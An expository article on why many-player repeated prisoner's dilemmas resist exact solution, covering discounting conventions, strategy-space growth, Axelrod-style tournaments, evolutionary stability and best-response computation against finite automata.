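# Why repeated prisoner's dilemmas with many players resist exact solution, and how assumptions about discounting and memory make them tractable

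## Setting up the game: players, payoffs, discounting and what counts as a solution

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate. In the repeated version, the same players meet round after round and can react to what happened earlier. Economists, biologists, political scientists and computer scientists use this version to study how cooperation can arise when no authority enforces it.

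A single round is easy to solve. Repeating the game makes it harder, because a strategy's payoff then depends on how the other players react to it, and a large group soon has too many possible reactions for a computer to list. Modellers therefore simplify the game with assumptions, mostly about how much the players care about the future and how much of the past they take into account.

### One round with two players

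According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* gives the best-known payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

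Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A self-interested player therefore defects whatever the other does, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Many authors also require that steady cooperation earn at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since taking turns would average 2.5.

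The two players' payoffs need not match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma as long as each player's own payoffs make defection the better move and mutual cooperation better than mutual defection. These conditions don't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's.

### One round with five players

There are several ways to extend the dilemma to a group, and they create different incentives. In one version, a benefit appears only when enough people contribute, as when a candidate needs enough supporters to vote in order to win. Defection is not always the better move in this version, because a player does better to contribute when that contribution would bring the total up to the required number.

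The public goods game avoids that complication. In a game with five players, each may put 1 unit into a common pool or keep it. The pool doubles, and all five share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor, so contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
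|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 |

If all five players contribute, each gets 1. If one defects, the defector gets 1.6 and the four contributors get 0.6 each. If only one contributes, that player loses 0.6, and if all defect, each gets 0.

The multiplier can take values other than 2. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, a 2025 paper, treats the public goods game as a many-player prisoner's dilemma whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players. The group then gains from each contribution, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* sets three more general conditions for a many-player dilemma: players never lose when others cooperate, defectors do better than cooperators in the same group,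 and universal cooperation beats universal defection. The payoffs in the table satisfy all three.

### Strategies and histories

Game theorists call a single round the stage game. In the standard model, after each round every player sees what everyone did, and the record of all past rounds is called the history. A strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history, including those that following the strategy would never produce. It is pure if it always specifies a definite move and mixed if it assigns probabilities to moves.

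Strategies include "always defect" and grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Tit for tat, which won Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move.

The outcome depends heavily on how the game ends. If the players know that round 20 is the last, they will defect in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Round 19 then cannot influence round 20, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails if there is no last round, or if every round has the same chance of being followed by another. Uncertainty about the end date is not enough on its own. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, distinguishes a constant chance of ending from an uncertain end that must come before some fixed date. In the second case, the time left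 shrinks towards zero, so the game behaves like a finite one.

### Two ways to total the payoffs

A player in an infinitely repeated game receives an endless stream of payoffs and needs some way to compare one stream with another. Adding up the payoffs doesn't work, because 3 per round forever and 1 per round forever both sum to infinity.

One remedy is to give later rounds less weight. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. Counting the first round as round 0, the payoff in round t gets weight δ^t, and the discounted sum is

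u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round adds up to 30. Authors usually multiply this sum by 1 − δ, which gives 3 here and puts the result on the same scale as a single round's payoff.

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* works through an example with Axelrod's payoffs. A player who always defects against a grim-trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a normalised total of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Cooperating throughout would give 3. The two totals are equal at δ = 0.5, so defection is the better choice below that value (it gives 4 at δ = 0.25) and the worse choice above it (2 at δ = 0.75).

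The other remedy drops the weights and uses the average payoff, also called the limit of means, which is the limit of the mean payoff per round as the number of rounds grows without bound. Always defecting against grim trigger now earns exactly 1, because the 5 from the first round does not affect the limit. Payoffs from any finite number of rounds have no effect either, so a player could blunder for the first million rounds without lowering their average payoff, provided that the others' later play did not change.

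The average can also fail to exist. If both players cooperate for 1 round, defect for 10, cooperate for 100, and so on, their running average keeps swinging between about 2.8 and about 1.2. Deterministic strategies that a machine with finite memory can carry out avoid this problem, because play between them eventually falls into a cycle. Rasmusen also describes an overtaking criterion, which ranks one payoff stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead.

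*Repeated Games* calls the discounted sum times 1 − δ an average, and *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) calls it the "discounted average payoff". Using "average payoff" only for the undiscounted mean would help avoid confusion.

### What "high discounting" means

A discount factor δ near 1 describes patient players, who value the next round almost as much as the present one, while a factor near 0 describes impatient players. Economists also use a discount rate r, which works like an interest rate. Because δ = 1/(1 + r), a high discount rate means impatience. Rasmusen writes that with a very high rate "the game almost returns to being one-shot".

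"High discounting" can therefore mean a high factor or a high rate, which are opposite assumptions. Even the word "rate" is ambiguous, because it sometimes refers to the factor. *Repeated Games* at one point calls its δ a discount rate, and the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* use "discount rate" for a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies future payoffs, which is a factor.

Some papers also reverse the meaning of δ. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) weights round t by (1 − δ)^t, so a small δ means patient players. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses the same convention but explicitly calls 1 − δ the discount factor. Converting a result from either paper to the usual notation requires swapping δ and 1 − δ.

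| Discount factor δ | Discount rate r | Reversed symbol (1 − δ) | Expected rounds, if δ is the chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.9 | about 11% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 900% | 0.9 | about 1.1 |

The last column uses a second interpretation of δ, as the probability that the game continues after each round. The mathematics is the same. Burkov and Chaib-draa find this interpretation more natural for artificial agents, because it is doubtful that a machine should value the future as people do, while any machine can break down. The two interpretations can also be combined. If players discount at rate r and the game ends after each round with probability θ, the discount factor is (1 − θ)/(1 + r). A 5% discount rate and a 10% chance of ending give about 0.86. Most of the theory assumes that all players have the same δ, although the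 definition does not require it.

### Best responses, equilibria and threats

A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other, given the other players' strategies. In the stage game, defection is a best response whatever the others play. In the repeated game, the best response depends on the others' strategies. For example, always defecting is best against someone who always defects, but a patient player facing grim trigger does best by cooperating.

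A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two sufficiently patient players who use grim trigger. The comparison counts only payoffs from the course the game would actually take, so an equilibrium can include threats that no sensible player would carry out.

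For example, two patient players who both use tit for tat are in Nash equilibrium and cooperate forever. If one of them defects once and both then follow the rule, they alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 each. The injured player would do better to ignore the defection and keep getting 3 each round, so the threat to retaliate is not credible.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every history, including histories that nobody expects. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect in the prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough. Once someone has defected, everyone defects forever, including the original offender, and nobody can gain by cooperating alone. This result depends on the stage game. Burkov and Chaib-draa give a different game in which carrying out the punishment earns the punisher −2 a round and giving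 in earns −1. Grim trigger is still a Nash equilibrium there, but it is not subgame-perfect.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible, so it limits how harsh a punishment can be. With Axelrod's numbers it is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 and an opponent who defects allows no more. In the five-player game it is 0. No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than their minmax payoff, because they could get at least that much by switching to better replies.

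With three or more players, the definition must also specify whether the punishers can coordinate their random choices. Borgs and colleagues require them to randomise independently, whereas Halpern and colleagues allow coordination, which in some games can lower the victim's payoff further. The choice does not affect the five-player example, because the worst the others can do to a player is defect.

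### Three meanings of "solve"

*Multiagent Learning I* discusses what it means to solve a game. If all the players receive the same payoffs, they face a joint planning problem and can look for the plan with the highest payoff. When their interests differ, there is no single quantity to maximise, and "solving" a repeated game can mean any of three tasks.

One way to solve the game is to find a best response, which is the problem a player faces. The modeller must know the other players' strategies, or at least have beliefs about them, and looks for the strategy that earns the most against them.

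Another is to find one equilibrium, given only the stage game and the discount factor. This is trivial in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, because everyone defecting after every history is an equilibrium. Burkov and Chaib-draa prove more generally that repeating an equilibrium of the stage game regardless of history is always subgame-perfect. In the five-player example, this equilibrium gives everyone a payoff of 0. Proofs that finding an equilibrium is hard must therefore concern other stage games, and they do not automatically carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. A modeller of cooperation usually wants an equilibrium with high payoffs, which is a stricter requirement.

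The most ambitious task is to describe all the equilibria. Burkov and Chaib-draa divide it into finding the payoffs that equilibria can produce and describing the strategies that produce them. The payoffs may fill a region that can be drawn on paper. The strategies are far more numerous, partly because Nash equilibrium restricts behaviour so little after events that never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a player who always defects unless the opponent cooperates at, say, the fifteenth move. Against an opponent who always defects, the exception is never triggered, so this strategy does exactly as well as plain defection and yields another equilibrium.

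All three tasks have the same answer in the stage game. Defection is each player's best response whatever the others do, so universal defection is the only equilibrium.

### How fast the numbers grow

Solving a repeated game by listing every strategy and comparing the results is impractical even when the game is short. Rasmusen notes that a two-player prisoner's dilemma of five rounds gives each player over two billion strategies. A pure strategy specifies a move for the first round and, for each later round, a move for every sequence of moves the other player could have made so far. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations with two options in each, or 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 strategies.

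With a third player, the other two can make four combinations of moves each round. The number of situations rises to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341, and the number of strategies to 2^341, which has 103 digits. These counts ignore the player's own past moves, because the strategy already determines them. But subgame perfection also depends on what players would do after departing from their own strategies. If a strategy has to cover those cases, two players are enough to reach 2^341.

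The payoff table grows more slowly, but it grows with every extra player, even in a one-round game. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (2018) notes that n players with two moves each can produce 2^n outcomes. A full table lists each player's payoff in every outcome, so it contains n·2^n numbers.

| Players | Full payoff table | Table if players are interchangeable | Pure strategies over five rounds |
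|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2^31 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 2^341 |
| 5 | 160 | 10 | 2^69,905 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 40 | 2 to the power of about 7.6 × 10^22 |

The third column shows how much symmetry reduces the number of payoffs we need to specify. In a symmetric game, as *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* notes, it matters only how many of the others cooperate, not which ones. Each possible count needs one payoff for cooperating and one for defecting, so there are 2n numbers in total. For five players, these are the ten entries in the table of payoffs above.

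Some of the saving remains if the players differ but each one's payoff still depends only on that player's own move and the number of others who contribute. The payoffs can then be described with 2n² numbers, or 50 for five players and 800 for twenty. The full table is needed when it matters who contributes, for instance because some pairs of players work well together and others do not.

Symmetry helps less with strategies. If each of the five players reacts only to how many others contributed, the number of situations a player can face over five rounds falls from 69,905 to 781, which still leaves each player with 2^781 possible strategies.

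A game with this many strategies can still be easy to solve. Backward induction from a known last round solves the five-round game in a few lines, for two players or twenty, without listing any strategies. An infinitely repeated game has no last round to start from, and it has infinitely many strategies.

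## Looking for a strategy that is best against everyone: why two players are enough to rule it out

In the stage game, defection is a best response whatever the other players do, so a player can choose it without knowing anything about them. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod states that if the discount factor is high enough, no strategy in the repeated game earns at least as much as every alternative against every possible opponent. The proof needs only one opponent and two strategies that this opponent might be using.

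### The proof

Suppose first that the opponent always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates in the first round gets 0 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most δ/(1 − δ). Defecting throughout earns 1/(1 − δ), which is 1 more than that maximum. Every best response to this opponent therefore defects in the first round.

Now suppose that the opponent plays grim trigger. As in the earlier example, cooperating throughout beats always defecting when δ is above 1/2. No other plan that opens with defection does better than always defecting, because the opponent then defects forever, and nobody can get more than 1 a round from a permanent defector. With δ above 1/2, every best response to grim trigger therefore cooperates in the first round. No first move suits both opponents, so no strategy is a best response to both. With δ = 0.9, the highest totals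 a player can reach after each first move, before multiplying by 1 − δ, are:

| First move | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 30 |
| Defect | 10 | 14 |

Choosing the first move at random does not help. A player who cooperates on that move with probability p falls short of the best total, on average, by at least p against the permanent defector and by at least 16(1 − p) against grim trigger. No value of p makes both losses zero.

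The condition on δ matters because if players are impatient enough, no later reward can make up for what they lose by cooperating now, and always defecting is best against everyone.

With more than two players, there is still no strategy that is best against everyone. In the five-player public goods game, a player who contributes alongside four permanent defectors loses 0.6 in the first round and gains nothing later. If the other four play grim trigger, contributing in every round earns 1/(1 − δ), while defecting in the first round earns 1.6 and then nothing. Contributing is better when δ is above 0.375, so the best first move depends on the others' strategies.

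### Why defection stops being dominant

In the stage game, we compare a player's two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. In the repeated game, we hold fixed the other player's strategy, which is a rule for reacting to earlier moves. If a player switches from cooperation to defection in round one, an opponent using grim trigger still follows the same rule but now defects from round two onwards.

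The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unconditional defection is best if the other strategies ignore the history of play. Defection loses this advantage against opponents who react. According to Axelrod, the best choice depends in particular on whether the other player's strategy allows mutual cooperation to develop.

A player might try to identify the opponent before choosing a reply, but the opponent also reacts to the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a three-move test that can tell apart a list of familiar strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect. The player defects, then does the opposite of the opponent's first move, then cooperates. The opening defection rules out any cooperation with grim trigger before the test can identify it.

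### When the players know the last round

When players know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Cressman (1996) confirms that this is the only Nash equilibrium outcome and proves that mutual defection is also stable when strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs.

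Even so, always defecting is not a best response to every strategy. Over 20 rounds without discounting, it earns 5 + 19 = 24 against grim trigger, but cooperating for 19 rounds and defecting in the last earns 57 + 5 = 62. Even in a two-round game, defecting twice against tit for tat earns 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 8.

Backward induction concludes only that a rational opponent would not play grim trigger or tit for tat, so these figures don't contradict it. That conclusion depends on strong assumptions about what the players know of each other's rationality, and it can fail if they have a little doubt. Suppose a player in the 20-round game thinks the opponent either always defects or plays grim trigger. The player could cooperate until the opponent defects, and defect in the last round regardless. Compared with always defecting, this plan loses 1 point against an opponent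 who always defects and gains 38 against grim trigger, so it is better if the chance of facing grim trigger is above 1 in 39.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people in long games of known length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

### What the tournaments found

The proof uses two extreme opponents, so some strategy might still do best against any realistic mixture of opponents. Axelrod's computer tournaments are the best-known evidence on this question.

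*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes Axelrod's first tournament. In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most total points won, regardless of how many matches it had won. Two players who cooperated in every round would each have earned 600 points in a match, and two who always defected would each have earned 200. Tit for tat came first with an average of 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

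The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for strategies that never defect first. They scored close to 600 against each other, so their ranking depended largely on how they did against two lower-placed programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat got 597 points against one of them, Graaskamp's, while the runner-up got only 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have beaten tit for tat by more than 200 points in total, going by the published scores.

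Rapoport and colleagues also tested the tournament format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and having the group winners meet in a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. The finalists were usually nice programs with almost identical scores, so this result is better evidence that the ranking was fragile than that one program was better than the other.

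Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries. Axelrod had sent the entrants an analysis of the first tournament, but this time they did not know how long each match would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the match, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair.

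In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs working again. They ran the contest 25,000 times because some entries make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Axelrod had run the contest only once, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

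Knight and colleagues next added strategies from a modern software library. With up to four newcomers, tit for tat still won at least 60% of the tournaments. When all 209 joined, for a field of 272, a strategy trained by a learning algorithm came first, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Knight and colleagues attributed tit for tat's earlier success to a very cooperative field. Many entrants knew that it had won the first contest and designed their programs to resemble it or to work well with programs like it.

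The widest comparison comes from Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and entered each group in four tournaments, for about 45,600 tournaments in total. The standard type had a fixed number of rounds, the second added noise that sometimes flipped a player's move, the third had a random ending, and the fourth had both noise and a random ending. Their main results for the last three types cover only tournaments in which the chance of a flipped move and the chance of ending after any given round were each at most 10%. The table shows the four strategies that each came first in one type, along with the best all-rounder, ranked by their typical finishing position.

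| Strategy | Standard | Noise | Random ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 1st | 9th | 4th | below 15th |
| DBS | 13th | 1st | below 15th | below 15th |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 2nd | 14th | 1st | below 15th |
| Raider | below 15th | below 15th | below 15th | 1st |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |

The all-rounder, trained with noise by a learning algorithm, did well everywhere but did not come first in any column. Tit for tat did not make the top 15 in any column. The strategies whose names begin with "Evolved" had some advantage because they were trained against strategies from the same library.

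Short games favour different strategies again. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), included matches whose chance of ending after each round ranged from 0 to 1, and always defecting ranked second among the 195 strategies.

Entrants can also influence which opponents a strategy faces. Glynatsi and Knight describe a 2004 contest with more than 200 entries, in which a Southampton University team submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise one program's score. The team took the top three places.

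### Is tit for tat the answer anyway?

Tit for tat is arguably a good general-purpose strategy. Against a permanent defector it loses only the first round, and against grim trigger it cooperates throughout, so it gets both totals in the "Cooperate" row of the first table. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, willing to forgive and easy to understand. When he recalculated the second tournament's results with various types of opponent made five times as common, tit for tat came first in all but one case.

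That makes tit for tat a good compromise in fields like Axelrod's, but not a best response to everyone. Against a player who always cooperates, it earns 3 a round when defecting would earn 5. Only a defection would distinguish an unconditional cooperator from another nice player, and tit for tat never defects first.

Mistakes cause tit for tat more trouble, because one slip between two players using it starts them alternating defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that, in a long game, any error rate between 0 and 1/2 lowers their average payoff to that of two players choosing at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, this is 2.25 a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance of error to the second tournament, Borufsen's program finished tenth, still ahead of tit for tat.

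Which strategy wins also depends on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different strategies won under different payoff tables, all of them prisoner's dilemmas.

Around the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, researchers staged several new contests. In the one closest to his original design, tit for tat finished 14th out of 50. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, played tit for tat for six rounds to classify its opponent, then switched to a strategy chosen for that type. Its designer had guessed which strategies people would enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the win to one correct guess, that there would be few unconditional cooperators to exploit.

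### Populations have no final winner either

Evolutionary stability is a much weaker requirement than being best against everyone. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, any rare alternative earns less. The strategy therefore mostly has to do well against itself. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy meets even this requirement.

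The difficulty comes from alternatives that earn exactly as much as the established strategy. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates also gets 3 every round. Nothing selects against such players, so their numbers can grow by chance. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses this example to show how defectors can invade the population.

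With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, a permanent defector gets a normalised payoff of 1.4 against tit for tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator, while the existing players get 3 against each other. Defectors therefore do better than the existing players once more than about 44% of the population cooperates unconditionally.

Universal defection is open to a similar two-step invasion. A suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the opponent, earns the same as everyone else in a population of defectors. Once it is common enough, players who cooperate for two rounds and then copy the opponent can spread, because they draw the suspicious players into lasting cooperation. At δ = 0.9, the suspicious players need to make up a little over 10% of the population.

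García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that every equilibrium has a two-step way out if the game is likely enough to continue. First, a newcomer changes some of the strategy's instructions for histories that never arise while everyone follows it, which leaves the newcomer's payoff the same. That change can then let another strategy invade. In their 2018 simulations, populations of 512 and 1,024 players went back and forth between cooperation and defection, even with no limit on how complex a strategy could become.

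The result depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a reply to the original argument, shows that a pure strategy can be stable if errors are always possible and the strategy is the best response to itself after every sequence of moves. Errors make every history possible, so instructions that would otherwise go unused affect payoffs. But both always defecting and a modified tit for tat meet these conditions, so they do not identify one best strategy.

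The proofs also assume that newcomers can use any strategy, whereas many population models include only a few. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compared a model containing only tit for tat, always cooperate and always defect with one containing every strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move. The three-strategy model overestimated how much cooperation would evolve. It favored cooperation from the start, since two of its three strategies never defect first.

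## Computing a best response when the other players' rules are known

A player's best strategy depends on the rules the other players follow. A player who knows those rules can work out in advance how the others will react to any sequence of moves, so finding a best response becomes a planning problem for one person. Standard methods solve such problems exactly, and they are quick if there are few opponents and their rules are simple.

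### From opponents to a planning problem

The methods need rules that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can carry out. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, defines such a machine by its set of states, its starting state, the move it makes in each state, and the state it goes to after each possible move by the other player. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

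With several opponents, the joint state is a list of the state each of them is in. It contains everything about the past that can affect the future. The player therefore faces a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the joint states that the game can reach.
2. For each joint state and each possible move, write down the player's payoff for the round and the joint state that comes next.
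3. Calculate the value of each joint state, which is the highest discounted total the player can earn from there on.
4. In each joint state, choose a move that achieves this total.

The third step takes the most work, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose that making move a in joint state s earns u(s, a) and leads to joint state s′. The values then satisfy

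V(s) = max over a of [u(s, a) + δV(s′)]

If the opponents randomise, u(s, a) is an expected payoff and V(s′) becomes an average over the states that might come next.

Value iteration solves these equations by starting with a value of 0 for every state, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating the calculation with the results as the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its original size takes 7 passes at δ = 0.5 and about 460 at δ = 0.99. Linear programming finds the same values in a single optimisation, as the smallest numbers for which V(s) is at least u(s, a) + δV(s′) for every state and every move.

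The best response only has to track the joint state, so it is also a finite automaton. Nachbar and Zame point out in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that there may be no method for finding it that an automaton could carry out, although a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always find it.

### The five-player game

In the five-player public goods game, suppose the other four players contribute in the first round, and after that each of them contributes whenever at least three of their four fellow players did so in the previous round.

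These opponents tolerate one defector. If the player defects, each of the others still sees three contributions, so all four keep contributing. The player then earns 1.6 in every round, compared with 1 from contributing. Since 1.6 is the highest payoff in the game, always defecting is best at any δ.

Now suppose that each of the others contributes only if all four of their fellow players did. After one defection by the player, each of them sees three contributions and stops. From then on, each sees at most one, so none of them ever contributes again. Only two joint states can occur: either all four contribute or all four defect. The second has a value of 0, because defecting there earns nothing and contributing loses 0.6 a round. The value of the first satisfies

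V = max(1 + δV, 1.6)

Contributing forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1.6 when δ is above 0.375, the same threshold as against grim trigger.

With δ = 0.5, the first pass of value iteration favours defection because it counts only one round, in which defecting gives 1.6 and contributing gives 1. On the second pass, contributing gives 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8, which beats 1.6. Later passes give 1.9, 1.95 and so on, approaching the exact value of 2. With δ = 0.3, contributing reaches only 1.48 on the second pass, and defection stays ahead.

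Raising the required number of contributions from three to four thus reverses the best response for any player with δ above 0.375. Lowering it below three does not change the best response, because the four opponents can still keep one another contributing without the player's help.

The method also works when the opponents follow different rules. An opponent is strict if they require four contributions and tolerant if they require three. The table gives the best response to each mixture. Always defecting is best when δ is below the stated value.

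| Strict opponents (out of four) | Best response | Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always defect | Any δ | 1.6 |
| 1 | Alternate, defecting first | δ above about 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Always contribute | δ above 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Always contribute | δ above about 0.44 | 1 |
| 4 | Always contribute | δ above 0.375 | 1 |

The second row would be hard to guess. If the player defects, the one strict opponent defects in the next round. If the player contributes in that round, the tolerant opponents each see three contributions and the strict one sees four, so all of them contribute in the round after. The player can then defect again, earning 1.6 and 0.6 in alternate rounds, but defecting twice in a row would end cooperation permanently.

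With two or more strict opponents, a single defection ends cooperation, but the tolerant opponents still contribute for one more round. That extra round makes defection more tempting, so the threshold is higher with two strict opponents than with four.

If the player does not discount, the search is simpler still. Chen notes that the best average payoff against an automaton is the highest average over any loop of states the player can reach and repeat. The same holds for several opponents treated as one large machine. Against one strict opponent, the player averages 1 a round by always contributing, 1.1 by alternating, and 0 by letting cooperation collapse.

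### Too many joint states

If each of the n − 1 opponents has m internal states, there are up to m^(n−1) joint states. The player has fewer states to track if all the opponents use the same rule and react only to how many others contributed, because then only the number of opponents in each state matters.

| Players | 2 states each | 2 states, same rule | 10 states each | 10 states, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
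| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 10,000 | 715 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 20 | 10^19 | 6,906,900 |

If each opponent's rule has two states, there are fewer joint states than entries in the game's full payoff table, which has about 21 million entries for 20 players. If each rule has ten states, a computer could store the payoff table and every opponent's rule but could not list all the joint states.

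In *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, Gilboa (1988) studied the general problem of finding an automaton that is a best response to the opponents' automata in a given game. Gilboa proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With five players, for example, doubling the number of states per opponent multiplies the number of joint states by 16. Adding players raises the power. Burkov and Chaib-draa omit the condition on the number of players when they summarise this result, which makes it sound more encouraging than it is for large groups.

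Despite Gilboa's negative result, not every large group is hard to deal with. In the five-player examples, only two or three of the 16 joint states occurred. But even simple opponents can produce many joint states. Four opponents who repeat fixed patterns of 2, 3, 5 and 7 rounds have 17 internal states between them, and their combined pattern repeats only after 210 rounds.

Limiting the player's own memory can make a best response harder to compute. According to Burkov and Chaib-draa, Christos Papadimitriou studied this in 1992 for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, capping the number of states in the player's machine. There is an efficient way to check whether a machine is a best response only if the cap is at least the number of states in the opponent's machine.

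### When the opponent might be using one of several rules

A player may know which machines an opponent could be using, and how likely each one is, but not which one the opponent is using. The player must then track what state each machine would now be in and which machines are still consistent with the opponent's moves. The number of combinations grows with the number of possible machines, much as it does with the number of opponents.

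The best response is easy to compute in a two-player game where the opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, opening with cooperation instead of defection gains 16 points against grim trigger and loses 1 against a permanent defector, so cooperation is the better opening if the chance of facing grim trigger is above 1 in 17. The opponent's first move then shows which rule it is following.

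Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that finding a best response and checking whether a given automaton is one are both not polynomial in general, even with only two players. Both problems become polynomial if the number of automata the opponent might be using is known in advance, for instance because their size is limited. They remain polynomial even if the player is also unsure about the payoffs.

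### One rule for several opponents

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, studied two-player games in which the opponent chooses moves at random, with probabilities that depend on a fixed number of previous rounds and are never zero. They proved that a player maximising average payoff always has a pure best response to such an opponent, and so never needs to randomise.

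Wang and Lin first looked at memory-one strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which react only to the outcome of the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. They showed that if a player varies one of these probabilities and keeps the rest fixed, the payoff changes in only one direction, if at all. The player can therefore move each probability in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff. That leaves only 16 pure rules to compare, and one of them, repeating one's own last move, amounts to always cooperating or always defecting.

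For opponents with longer memories, Wang and Lin used a Markov decision process and linear programming. One of their examples is an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.1 if the player has defected twice in a row and with probability 0.9 otherwise. The best response is to alternate between cooperation and defection, which never triggers the lower probability. It earns 2.7 on average in the cooperative rounds and 4.6 in the others, for an overall average of 3.65. (Wang and Lin give 2.67, which doesn't fit the rule as they describe it.)

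The result changes if a player has to use one rule in several separate games. Wang and Lin considered a tournament in which a player meets ten opponents one at a time, using the same memory-one strategy against all ten. Nine of the opponents share a rule, and the best response to it is to always cooperate, which earns 2 a round, while the best response to the tenth is to always defect, which earns 4. The best pure rule for the whole tournament is tit for tat, which averages 1.90, but a rule that sometimes randomises averages 2.02.

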